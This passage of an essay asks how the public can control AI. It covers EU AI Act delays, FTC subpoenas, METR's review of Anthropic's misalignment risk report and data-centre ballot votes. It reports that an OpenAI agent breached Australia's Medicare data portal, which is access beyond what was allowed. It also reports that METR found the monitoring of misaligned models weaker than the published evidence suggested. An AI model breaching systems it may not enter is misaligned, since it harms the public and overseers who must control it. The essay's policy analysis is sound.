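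A ministry that wants the dragonflies for itself would be a poor supervisor of the firm that breeds them. The objection counts against giving the executive sole control of AI. Democratic control would require elected bodies, courts and voters to be able to set limits and enforce them, including against the army. Nuclear technology is a discouraging precedent, because international inspectors check that fuel from civilian reactors does not end up in bombs, while the nuclear powers keep their own arsenals out of the inspectors' reach.

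None of this is a reason to leave the decisions to companies, because an unsupervised company can sell to an army too.

### Too slow, or pushed aside?

Schätzing attributes the lack of control to the slowness of society, while Philipp Theisohn, a professor of German literature in Zurich, blames the companies. In *Mit KI füttern wir eine kleine Kaste* ("With AI we are feeding a small caste"), an interview with Kedves (2025), he argued that AI is always collective work. He said that companies take published texts without asking and users improve the product every day as untrained and unpaid "prompt engineers", which results in a monopoly on knowledge that belongs to somebody else. With each prompt, he said, people feed a small caste that has little interest in democratic participation and direct access to political power. It removes any rule that hinders its business, so in his view deregulation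 and the dismantling of democracy suit it very well. Fifteen years ago Theisohn hoped that a superintelligence would deal with hunger and the climate while he read a good book, which is not far from what Schätzing told Deutsche Telekom. He now calls that hope "maximally naive", because society has made itself dependent on companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Google. He also expects that people who lose their jobs will not benefit from the free time. He goes too far when he says that using AI for the common good has become unimaginable, since in the same interview he is delighted that it can make charred ancient scrolls legible again.

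If lawmakers are merely slow, they can start earlier or make the companies wait, but starting earlier will achieve little if the companies are strong enough to remove the rules.

### What the public could decide in 2026

The European Union has come closest to making rules in advance. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as programs that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first of these dates is more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal.

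Elected politicians both passed and delayed the law, so the public had a say, though a remote one. But an applicant whom a program rejects in 2026 cannot yet invoke duties that begin in 2027, and voters who dislike the delay must wait for the next European election, in 2029. The Act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and provide for fines, but they do not require a company to get a permit before training one.

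The delay fits both explanations. The Commission argued that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, which is the kind of lag Schätzing described. But dozens of large European companies had also publicly asked for a two-year pause.

American regulators have stronger powers but can usually use them only after the fact. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding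 AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

Here a public authority does have enforcement power, since a court can compel a company to obey a subpoena. The investigation also fits poorly with Theisohn's description of the Trump government as Big Tech's natural ally, because the agency is part of that government. But the agency is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, which lets it pursue misleading promises or injuries to consumers, and it does not license models. Even Elmar could face action, because under American law a claim can be deceptive even if the person making it believes it. The agency would reach him only after he had offered his machine to the public, which in the novel would be too late.

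To judge a machine earlier, somebody has to look inside the company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did so in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, a problem Elmar's engineers also had without knowing it.

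METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Citizens who read only the published report therefore got too favourable a picture of the monitoring, and they could not demand the omitted examples. If METR had found the risk to be high, it could only have said so, because it had no power to forbid anything.

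In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not know there was anything to decide until it learned of the breach in September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

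For about three months, Australians could enforce nothing because they had not heard about the incident. Schätzing's explanation, that people adapt too slowly, therefore fails here. The missing safeguard was a duty to report such incidents promptly, which a parliament can impose without understanding how the agent works. Because the damage was small, Australia can still learn in the old way, by passing a law after the accident. That would not help with the kind of disaster Schätzing described to *Stern*.

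Voters had the most direct say over data centres. On 3 November 2026 Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). These votes are the only case here in which ordinary people could refuse before anyone had built anything, a choice Nordvisk never gave the people of Sierra County.

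Capital B's report gives the opponents' reasons as electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution, so they were hardly voting on superintelligence. A company that loses in one town can try the next, and the town that turned it down will get the same AI as everyone else. If enough places refused, the shortage of sites could slow the training of new models. But this would be an imprecise way to control AI, because a town can't know whether the computers in a data centre it keeps out would have trained a dangerous machine or helped a hospital read its scans.
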